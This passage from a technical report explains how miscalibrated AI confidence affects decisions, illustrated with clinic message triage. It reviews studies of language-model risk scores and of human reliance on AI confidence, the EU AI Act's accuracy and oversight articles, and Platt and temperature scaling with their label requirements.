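per message, here 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A decision on the right side costs nothing extra, however wrong the probability is. If the model gives 0.9 and the truth is 0.6, the clinic escalates either way. So a gap of 30 points can be harmless while a gap of 11 points, from 0.04 to 0.15, does real damage. ECE counts the 30-point gap as the larger error, which makes it a rough guide to harm at best.

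Higher stakes move the threshold towards 0 or 1. If a missed message is 99 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold is 0.01, and the clinic has to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. Few labelled test sets are large enough to check calibration at such low risks. Even if none of 100 messages with predicted risks in this range were urgent, the true rate could be about 3%.

### Referring uncertain cases

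Most clinics can also have a nurse read the message before anyone decides. Suppose her check costs 0.25 in the same units and always gives the right class. Leaving a message costs 9p on average, escalating it costs 1 − p, and referring it to the nurse costs 0.25. Referral therefore has the lowest average cost when p is between 0.25 / 9, or about 0.028, and 0.75. The clinic leaves messages below that range and escalates those above it. If the nurse sometimes errs, the expected cost of her errors adds to the 0.25 and the range narrows. It disappears once referral costs 0.9, which is the average cost of either leaving or escalating a message at p = 0.1.

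A referral band makes some miscalibration harmless. Messages with a stated probability of 0.04 and a true rate of 0.15 now go to the nurse, which is the right decision at either figure. Miscalibration still raises the cost when the stated probability and the true rate fall on opposite sides of an edge of the band. If the model gives 0.01 and the true rate is 0.05, the clinic leaves the messages unread at a cost of 45 per hundred, when checking them would have cost 25.

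Selective classification is a simpler version of this approach, in which the classifier acts alone when its confidence is above a cut-off and refers the remaining cases. A higher cut-off means more referrals but usually fewer errors among the accepted cases. With calibrated confidence, the clinic can estimate those errors without labels by adding up 1 minus the confidence over the accepted cases. If it accepts 1,000 cases at a stated confidence of 0.97, it expects 30 errors, but if the true accuracy at that level is 0.85, there are 150. If all 1,000 cases were predicted to be "routine", 150 urgent messages sit in the ordinary queue, at a cost of 1,350 instead of the expected 270.

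Overconfidence also reduces the number of referrals, so the people who might notice the problem see fewer cases. In the hospital group's test, the clinic's classifier was right on only 80% of the 600 predictions it made with confidence 0.95. Under a rule that refers everything below 0.9, the clinic would accept those 600 and expect 30 errors, but there would be 120. With the confidences corrected to 0.80 and 0.60, the same rule would refer every message. That would be inconvenient, but the clinic would know that the classifier was not good enough to work alone at that standard.

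### Language models as risk scores

Cruz and colleagues tested how far these problems affect language models in a task that resembles real risk scoring. Their software package turns records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, into text. The main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts about them, such as age and education. Two people with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so a good model should often give a middling probability. Likewise, two patients who send the same short message can differ in how urgently they need care.

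The researchers gave 17 models a multiple-choice question with the options A and B, and read off the probabilities of the two letters, averaging over both orders of the options. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so this is a test of the models without few-shot guidance. They scored the results on 160,000 people and compared them with two conventional models trained on 1.5 million records: logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They also asked the language models to state the probability as a number. Here AUROC and ECE both use the probability of a high income and not the confidence in the predicted class. These are some of the results:

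| Model | AUROC, letters | ECE, letters | Accuracy, letters | ECE, stated number | Accuracy, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 74% | 0.05 | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.27 | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.25 | 67% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 37% | 0.33 | 42% |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 74% | | |
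| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | 82% | | |

Both versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people better than logistic regression did but classified fewer of them correctly. Gemma 7B is an extreme case. It ranked people well but gave almost everyone a high probability of a high income, so the threshold of 0.5 put nearly everyone in the same class and accuracy fell to 37%. The scores contained the information needed for better decisions, but miscalibration made 0.5 a poor threshold.

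Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended on its training. With the letter probabilities, base models tended to give scores close to 0.5, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. On average, the base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 0.22. The difference remained when Cruz and colleagues reduced the evidence, starting with only two facts about each person and adding two at a time. Even with little evidence, the instruction-tuned version of another model, Mixtral 8x7B, spread its scores widely, so its confidence reflected its training more than the evidence.

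Asking for a number improved the calibration of most instruction-tuned models, though it lowered AUROC slightly on four of the five census tasks. Every task had at least one well-calibrated model, but it was not the same model on every task, so a clinic without labels would not know which one to pick. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better on this test, but the average errors of 10 to 26 points that Dhar and colleagues measured in 2026 are large enough to allow the same kind of failure.

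### Tuning a cut-off instead

The clinic can sometimes make up for miscalibrated probabilities by moving its cut-off. Suppose the model gives three groups of messages probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, and their true rates of urgency are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.50. The probabilities are too low, but they are in the right order. If the clinic wants to escalate groups with a true rate above 0.1, it can set the cut-off anywhere between 0.01 and 0.04 on the model's scale. It will then escalate the last two groups and leave the first, which are the same decisions it would make with a perfectly calibrated model.

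This is correct, and it can take fewer labels than calibrating the whole scale, because the clinic only has to find where the true rate crosses 0.1. But the clinic does need those labels. That a score of 0.02 corresponds to a true rate of 0.1 is a point on the calibration curve, which can't be determined from the raw scores alone.

A tuned cut-off also fits only one set of costs. If several doctors are ill and the cost of a needless escalation rises to 3, the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25. The right cut-off on the model's scale then lies between 0.04 and 0.30, and the clinic needs more labels to find it. With calibrated probabilities, it could replace 0.1 with 0.25. The same problem arises when the clinic uses one score for several decisions, such as whether to call an ambulance and whether to phone back the same day, because each has its own threshold.

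The order of the scores is enough in one common situation, when the nurse can read only a fixed number of messages. If she can read exactly 50 before lunch, she should read the 50 with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. The order does not show how many of the remaining messages are urgent, though, so the clinic still could not tell whether it needs a second nurse.

### Calibration within groups

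A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group it serves. Suppose it gives 100 messages from each of two patient groups a 0.8 probability of being urgent, when 90 of the first group's messages and 70 of the second's are urgent. Across all 200 messages, 160 are urgent, so the model is calibrated at 0.8. By the referral rule above, the clinic escalates all of them without a nurse's check. This produces 10 false alarms for the first group and 30 for the second, enough that checking the second group's messages first would be cheaper.

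The same pattern does more harm at the low end. Suppose the model gives both groups a probability of 0.02, and the true rates are 0.5% and 3.5%. The average is again right, and 0.02 is below the nurse's threshold for checking. In 1,000 messages from each group, the clinic would leave 5 urgent ones from the first group unread and 35 from the second. This could happen if patients writing in a second language described serious symptoms more mildly.

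The remedy is a stricter condition, which Cruz and colleagues write as

P(Y = 1 | score = r, group = g) = r

for every score r and every group g, where Y = 1 means that the event occurs. They checked it for the three largest racial groups in the census data and found clear failures in some models. For the same true chance of a high income, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people. For the instruction-tuned Yi 34B the difference was 0.13. If a lender used such scores with a single cut-off, a Black applicant would need a higher true probability to pass. These two models were the worst, most others showed no such striking gap, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

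Group errors are hard to repair without labels. A correction that uses only the score changes all messages with the same score equally, so it cannot raise one group to 0.9 and lower another to 0.7. That requires knowing each message's group and the true rate in each group. Dividing the data also leaves fewer labels per group, and a clinic can always find a finer division it has not checked. Overall calibration is still worth having, because a model that is miscalibrated overall must be miscalibrated for at least one group.

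One set of scores cannot in general be calibrated for different populations at once, so Cruz and colleagues told the models in each prompt that the data came from US residents surveyed in 2018. If 5% of messages are urgent at one clinic and 20% at another, the right probability of urgency for the same wording may differ between them. A method that works well on a benchmark may therefore still need to be checked on a clinic's own messages.

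### Calibrated scores that carry little information

The constant classifier in the previous section was perfectly calibrated but did not help the nurse, so a good decision needs discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose 5 of 100 messages are urgent. A model that gives every message a 0.05 probability of being urgent is calibrated, but 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.1, so the clinic escalates none of them, at a cost of 45. Escalating them all would cost 95, so 45 is the lowest cost possible without telling the messages apart.

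A second model, also calibrated, assigns a 0.20 probability of being urgent to 20 of the messages, 4 of which are urgent, and a probability of 0.0125 to the other 80, 1 of which is urgent. The clinic escalates the 20. The 16 needless escalations cost 16 and the one missed urgent message costs 9, for a total of 25.

A third model sorts the messages exactly as the second does, so its AUROC is the same, but it gives the 20 a probability of 0.05 and the others 0.002. The clinic now leaves every message, at a cost of 45, the same as with the constant score. Discrimination determines the lowest cost the clinic could reach, but a cost-based threshold is guaranteed to reach it only if the probabilities are calibrated.

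### How people use the confidence they see

So far the clinic has applied its rules mechanically. In practice, a nurse may see "urgent, 80%" on a screen and decide for herself, so calibrated confidence is useful only if she responds to it sensibly.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 272 US adults that comes close to a direct test. Participants used census data on 40 people to judge whether each earned more than $80,000. One group had no help, and four groups saw predictions from a conventional machine-learning model that was right on 32 of the 40. One of these four groups saw only the predictions. The other three also saw, respectively, the model's overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in each prediction, and its accuracy on similar people. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been right.

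| Help from the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without help. For a clinic that already shows predictions, the more relevant comparison is between the prediction alone and the prediction with confidence. These differed by 3.5 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the statistical significance is borderline.

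The researchers chose the model's eight errors so that its confidence was below 80% in half of them, hinting at the mistake, and above 80% in the other half. People who saw the confidence scores followed the model's low-confidence errors less often than people who saw only the prediction, and its high-confidence errors more often. So participants used the scores, and overconfident scores led them into errors. The group that saw accuracy on similar people showed the same pattern. It followed the overconfident errors slightly less often than the group that saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant.

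*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this experiment's findings to physicians and draws a stronger conclusion from them. Its abstract attributes the improvement to showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases, and describes that information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't show that it works better than confidence. The group that saw confidence scored a point higher than the group that saw accuracy on similar cases, and the two did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong predictions. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so whether the findings apply to doctors is untested.

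People often gain less from an AI's confidence than they could. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) studied ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty to people who classified 15 medical cases as cancer or benign. They were right 53% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 67% after, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Yet more than half of the participants had correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong. They had knowledge that could have corrected the AI, but they didn't know when to use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that, in a question-answering study, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. It also cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate when the AI's advice came with confidence scores.

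The kind of task may explain some of this disagreement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In one, 100 people, 20 in each of five conditions, worked out the missing panel in visual puzzles. People without AI got 24.6% right, and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probabilities for every option did best. It also had the highest recovery rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. The rate was 37.5% with probabilities and 16.2% with a language model's written explanation. But the four AI conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in recovery (p = 0.055 for recovery).

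In the other task, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| Support | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
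| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here probabilities did no better than the prediction alone, and only the AI's explanations lifted people above the AI's own accuracy. Those explanations did significantly better than each of the other three kinds of support. People who saw probabilities lost most of their points by rejecting right answers. A reader can check an argument in a logic question step by step, but a probability doesn't show where the error is. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy on this task, which looks like a copying error, so the test for recovery is less certain.

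We can learn little from these results about calibrated confidence in particular, because Cohen and colleagues selected questions so that the AI was wrong on four in ten. Even if its probabilities were calibrated on a full set of questions, they may not have been calibrated on the selected ones.

A referral system may also depend on people admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of questions and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the researchers prepared wrong answers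 in advance to rule out technical faults, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The third experiment also measured confidence, on a scale up to 100. Average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI a little less and improved their accuracy, but those with AI access still declined only 2% of the questions. When a later experiment added a reminder of the payment before every question, participants with AI access declined 8%, compared with 41% among people with the same incentives and no AI. Displaying the advice automatically gave much the same result.

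Because the researchers picked questions the AI would fail, these experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. The researchers also varied access to the AI and the size of the stakes but not the confidence attached to each answer, so a clear warning of low confidence might have restored some caution. Still, the results suggest that a clinic should not rely on a nurse to refer a case upwards once she has seen an AI answer. It is safer for the system to use the model's confidence to decide on referral before she sees the answer.

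Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) reached a similar design in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide alone where it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues described the benefit of showing people the prediction, beyond that of dividing the cases, as negligible.

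The visual puzzle results support the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that uses the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities is large enough, and the participant's answer otherwise. The rule's accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants who saw the probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from those participants' answers, so it is a benchmark and not a tested system.

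Calibration matters more when an AI's confidence determines which cases people review, because nobody checks the cases the AI handles alone. If a clinic accepts the AI's answers in 1,000 cases, expecting 30 errors, and there are actually 150, no nurse will catch the 120 extra errors.

Working with a better-calibrated AI may do less to help people judge their own certainty, which complicates the case for calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measured how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the calibration part of the Brier score, in which lower is better. Between the first and third phases of the experiment, this error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 for participants who worked with the original AI. For those who worked with a recalibrated version, it went from 0.062 to 0.068, a change that could easily be chance. The result is relevant to training staff,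 but it is not evidence that a miscalibrated score leads to better decisions about the case in hand. The cost calculations above still apply to any rule that acts on the score directly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. The annex also covers emergency patient triage. A tool that sorts a clinic's inbox could count as high-risk, depending on its intended purpose.

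The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no accuracy figure and does not mention calibration. A provider, the company that supplies the system, could apparently declare an accuracy of 90% without reporting whether the system's stated confidences can be trusted.

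The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups of people and information that helps deployers interpret the output. It is hard to see how a deployer could interpret an output such as "urgent, 80%" without knowing how often such predictions are right. This is an inference from the article's purpose, because its wording does not demand a calibration test.

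The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build and deliver high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, and override it or decide not to use it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The experiments on film questions and visual puzzles suggest that awareness may not be enough, since participants were free to reject the AI's advice but often failed to do so when it was wrong.

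None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need to comply were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU's product safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

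## Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration corrects a classifier's confidence without retraining the classifier. The developer fits a small function to some labelled cases, then passes the classifier's scores through it. The function has to be simple. *CalArena* (2026) explains that the labelled set is usually much smaller than the model's training data, so a flexible function would overfit the labelled set.

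### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. It turns a score s for one of two classes into a probability of that class:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B))

For the clinic, s can be the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "routine". With A = −1 and B = 0, the formula returns the model's own probability. Moving A towards 0 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and changing B shifts every probability towards one class.

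To find A and B, the clinic needs messages that someone has sorted. Let yᵢ be 1 if message i is urgent and 0 if it is routine. The clinic picks the A and B that minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Platt scaling uses the labels only in this sum, as the yᵢ. An urgent message with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes count heavily. Once A and B are fixed, correcting the probability for a new message requires no label.

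The offset B can change the predicted class. With A = −0.5 and B = 0.5, the probability that a message with s = 0.5 is urgent falls from 0.62 to 0.44, and the prediction becomes "routine". The prediction changes in the same way for every message with s between 0 and 1. The offset can also reorder confidences. Before scaling, the model calls a message with s = 2 urgent with confidence 0.88 and a message with s = −1.8 routine with confidence 0.86. With the same A and B, these confidences become 0.62 and 0.80. Platt scaling can therefore raise or lower both accuracy and the AUROC of confidence.

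Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, describe a case that needed the offset. They tested Jev, a commercial decision model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. A decision model reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Jev answered questions about Texas police reports of road crashes, and the researchers compared its answers with 2,416 human judgments. Its probabilities ranked the reports well but overstated how common the events were. They were also not extreme enough, and the log-odds had to be multiplied by 1.63. Platt scaling corrected both errors and cut ECE on held-out judgments from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

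### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reduced Platt's method to one number for any number of classes. They divide every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. If a message has logits 3 for "urgent" and 1 for "routine", the results are:

| T | Logits after division | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 and 2 | 0.98 |
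| 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.73 |

As T grows, the probabilities approach equality, and as T falls towards 0, the confidence approaches 1. A user who has only the model's probabilities can raise each one to the power 1/T and divide the results by their sum, which is equivalent to dividing the logits by T.

The developer again chooses T by minimising NLL on labelled cases. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes the loss in a form that shows where the labels come in:

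L(T) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{yᵢ = j} log p_T(j | xᵢ)

The indicator 1{yᵢ = j} is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so the label only determines which probability enters the sum.

For the hospital group's 1,000 labelled messages, the best temperature is about 2.1. It lowers the classifier's confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 to 0.80 and 0.57, close to the observed accuracies of 80% and 60%, and reduces ECE from 0.11 to about 0.01.

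Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so it never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it is Platt scaling with B = 0 and A = −1/T, and it also preserves the order of the confidences. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which used yes-or-no questions about causes, a higher temperature improved the ECE and Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, but its answers stayed the same and its AUROC barely changed.

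Temperature scaling therefore cannot fix poor discrimination. For the model described earlier that was equally accurate at both confidence levels, the best temperature is about 2.8, which gives confidences of 0.74 and 0.60. The first group still gets higher confidence, although its predictions are no more accurate than the second group's.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two messages has the higher confidence. Suppose a model sorts messages into nine classes. It gives one message 0.90 on the top class and 0.10 on a single other class, and gives another 0.92 on the top class and 0.01 on each of the other eight. At T = 2 the first confidence becomes 0.75 and the second 0.55, because the eight small probabilities all rise. Khan and Misri (2026) plotted this effect for Laya, an open decision model, in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*,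 where messages with the same original confidence ended up with different ones. Elsewhere they write that temperature leaves the order within a group of similar questions unchanged, but this is guaranteed only for two options.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues also tried two larger extensions of Platt's method. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full matrix and b a list of offsets, so each class's new logit can depend on all the old ones. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W, so each class has its own multiplier and offset. Either method can change the predicted class. For 77 classes, temperature scaling has 1 parameter, vector scaling 154 and matrix scaling 6,006.

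These are some of their results, as ECE in percentage points:

| Data | Classes | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 200 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| 20 News articles | 20 | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| SST film reviews | 2 | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

Matrix scaling made calibration much worse on datasets with 100 or more classes because it had to fit thousands of parameters to only a few thousand labelled images. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it improved little on temperature scaling. But these image classifiers had been trained on thousands of labelled examples of their task. A prompted language model may be biased toward one label word, and only a method with offsets can correct that.

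### The formula and the target

Temperature scaling divides the logits by T, and labels are only one way to choose T. Because T is a single unknown, one fact about the model, such as its accuracy, is enough to set it. If the clinic knew only that its classifier is right 72% of the time, it could choose the T that makes the mean confidence 0.72. That gives T = 2.0, almost the same as the fit to 1,000 labels. If the clinic wrongly believed that the accuracy was 90%, it would get T = 0.55, which would make the classifier more overconfident by raising confidences of 0.95 to 0.995 and 0.65 to 0.76.

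Some label-free methods keep the temperature formula but fit it to a target other than labels, such as a base model's confidence or the model's predictions of the demonstrations in its prompt. Temperature scaling works well with labels, but that is little evidence that these substitute targets are right.

When labels are available, temperatures are usually fitted to one right answer per question, but *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits them to a distribution over the options. If 70 of 100 nurses call a message urgent and the rest call it routine, the usual target is "urgent", while the distribution is 0.7 urgent and 0.3 routine. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) tests temperatures fitted to single labels on a dataset with 100 human judgments per example. It argues that a model with high confidence on a case that splits people about evenly is not calibrated in any meaningful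 sense, even if its answer matches the majority.

A method can also change both the formula and the target. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) corrects Jev's weekly stock-market forecasts with an offset alone:

log-odds after = log-odds before − average log-odds of the forecasts so far + log-odds of the historical rate

Suppose the clinic's records show that 10% of messages are urgent, while the classifier's log-odds average 0, or a probability of 0.5. The offset is then −2.2, which lowers a message's probability from 0.88 to 0.45. The offset requires no labeled messages. In the market study, it could be applied after four forecasts, whereas the Platt fit for Jev required 26 known outcomes. But the offset doesn't change the spread of the log-odds, so a model whose probabilities are too extreme in both directions stays too extreme.

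### How many labels the fit needs

Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, but it still needs more than a handful of labels. If the clinic drew 50 of the hospital group's messages at random, the fitted temperature would fall between about 1.6 and 3.1 in two draws out of three. The corrected confidence of the 0.95 group, which should be 0.80, would then lie between 0.72 and 0.87. With 10 messages, that range would be 0.60 to 0.92.

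Temperature scaling can also fail for very accurate classifiers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) shows that a best temperature exists only if the calibration set contains at least one error. If every prediction is right, the likelihood keeps increasing as T falls towards 0 and every confidence rises towards 1. A classifier that is right 97% of the time gets every example right in about three out of four samples of ten, so the clinic's fitted confidences would often imply that its classifier never errs.

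Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, measured the effect of the number of labels on a language-model classifier at Amazon. They used a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on product classification and gave it 12 new yes-or-no tasks without demonstrations. Their metric is a variant of ECE in which every bin counts equally, and its average was 0.070 before any correction. With labels drawn at random, it became:

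| Labels | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

Scaling with ten labels made calibration worse than no scaling, as did temperature scaling with 20. With 20 or more labels, vector scaling did better than temperature scaling, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found with many classes. Vector scaling has few parameters when there are only two classes, and its offsets can correct a model's preference for "yes" or "no".

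Hovsepian and colleagues also tried to choose the labelled examples better. Most logits fell in a narrow range, so a random sample held few examples in the ranges that needed the most correction. They therefore fitted a temperature on labels from similar tasks and used the difference between the raw and corrected confidence to estimate the error. They then either sampled more heavily where the estimated error was large or drew examples from every level of it. With vector scaling, the better of these two strategies cut the average error from 0.049 to 0.044 at 50 labels and from 0.042 to 0.038 at 100. They put the overall gain at about 10%. That is smaller than the variation between tasks, and the true gain may be smaller still because they picked the best of several combinations after comparing them. The strategy also requires labels from similar tasks, and a clinic would probably have no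 such tasks, whereas Amazon had thousands.

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), the consultancy Verne's own test from October 2026, gives a more favourable figure for temperature scaling. Jev sorted the messages, which come from the public Banking77 dataset, into 77 classes with 79.5% accuracy and a mean confidence of 88.1%. One temperature fitted on 50 labels cut the median ECE on the remaining messages by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it was 0.058, so the remaining error came from the limits of a single temperature rather than a shortage of labels. Jev also gave the right class a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of the messages, and no temperature can raise a probability of 0.

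*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.073 and an accuracy of 82.1% for Jev on 616 Banking77 messages, close to the consultancy's figures, but gives no corrected ECE for that dataset. On four social-science tasks taken together, one temperature fitted on separate labelled cases cut Jev's ECE from 0.251 to 0.038. However, Jev's accuracy on those tasks was between 50% and 66%, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers so poorly that it could answer almost none of the cases at a 5% error rate. Rafe and Das note that scaling cannot improve this separation.

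Khan and Misri counted the labels more systematically, on 1,065 items for Laya. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, fitted each group separately and averaged ECE over the groups:

| Correction | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.143 |
| Temperature, 10 labels per group | 0.089 |
| Temperature, 320 labels per group | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling, 320 labels per group | 0.046 |

Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at about 40 labels per group. The researchers fitted Platt scaling to the confidence itself, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes, so in this form it cannot change a prediction. Another language model wrote and labelled all the items, which limits how well the counts apply to real messages.

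Ten labels per group were enough here but too few at Amazon, probably because the original error was larger here. A rough correction improves a model that is off by 14 points but can easily harm one that is off by 7, and a clinic without a test set doesn't know which case applies. For temperature scaling, 50 to 100 labels from the task look like a reasonable minimum, and reaching a lower calibration error takes more. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), temperature scaling of an image classifier reached an ECE of 0.024 with 250 labels and 0.011 with 5,000.

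Fitting a separate correction for each patient group multiplies the number of labelled cases needed. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, reduce that number by fitting a three-parameter curve to each group while also using data from the other groups. Temperature scaling is a special case of that curve. They also show that comparing groups directly can take many labelled cases. In their simulation, one group made up a fifth of the data, and the classifier caught 95% of positive cases in one group and 90% in the other. Estimating that five-point difference to within one point took at least 96,000 labelled cases.

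### Labels from another task

Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. A few-shot user is more likely to have labels from some other task, and the right temperature varies a great deal between tasks. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted temperatures to the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B and found 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

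At Amazon, the best correction from other tasks' labels barely moved the average error, from 0.070 to 0.068. It did make the error more even across the 12 tasks, since the standard deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.027. Two other studies found harm:

- *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) fitted a temperature on synthetic documents. It cut ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on other synthetic documents, but it raised NLL from 0.123 to 0.232 on a public dataset of spoken commands with four options.
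- *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), a report on a Turkish decision model, found that a temperature fitted on validation data raised smooth ECE from 0.027 to 0.045 on customer-support questions that the model had not trained on.

A change in the number of options alone can make a fitted temperature unsuitable. Kev-9B, another open decision model, ships with a temperature of 2.30 fitted on questions with few options. Rafe and Das ran it on a task with 150 options, where its ECE was 0.051 at a temperature of 1 and 0.377 at 2.30. For example, if the top option has a probability of 0.90 and a single rival has the rest, a temperature of 2.30 lowers the confidence to 0.72. If 149 rivals share the rest equally, the confidence falls to 0.13, because every rival gains probability.

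Mixing tasks in the calibration set does not solve the problem either. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 on questions with three to five options. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the questions together, ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173, even though NLL, which the fit was designed to reduce, fell slightly from 0.694 to 0.660. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) points out that a lower NLL does not guarantee a lower calibration error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this by choosing the temperature that minimises ECE directly, but that required 1,000 labelled questions from the same dataset.

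Khan and Misri found that even with a separate temperature for each group, calibration was worse when the labels came from other datasets. When they fitted the temperatures on six of their seven datasets and tested on the seventh, the average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 when all seven contributed labels. Two datasets ended up worse calibrated than with no correction.

Platt and temperature scaling sometimes improve calibration outside the domain of the labels they were fitted on. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), they did so for Qwen2.5 and Mistral v0.3, but not significantly for Llama 3.1. A user without labels from the task cannot tell in advance whether scaling will help. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), the usual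 practice is to fit a new temperature for each model on each new dataset.

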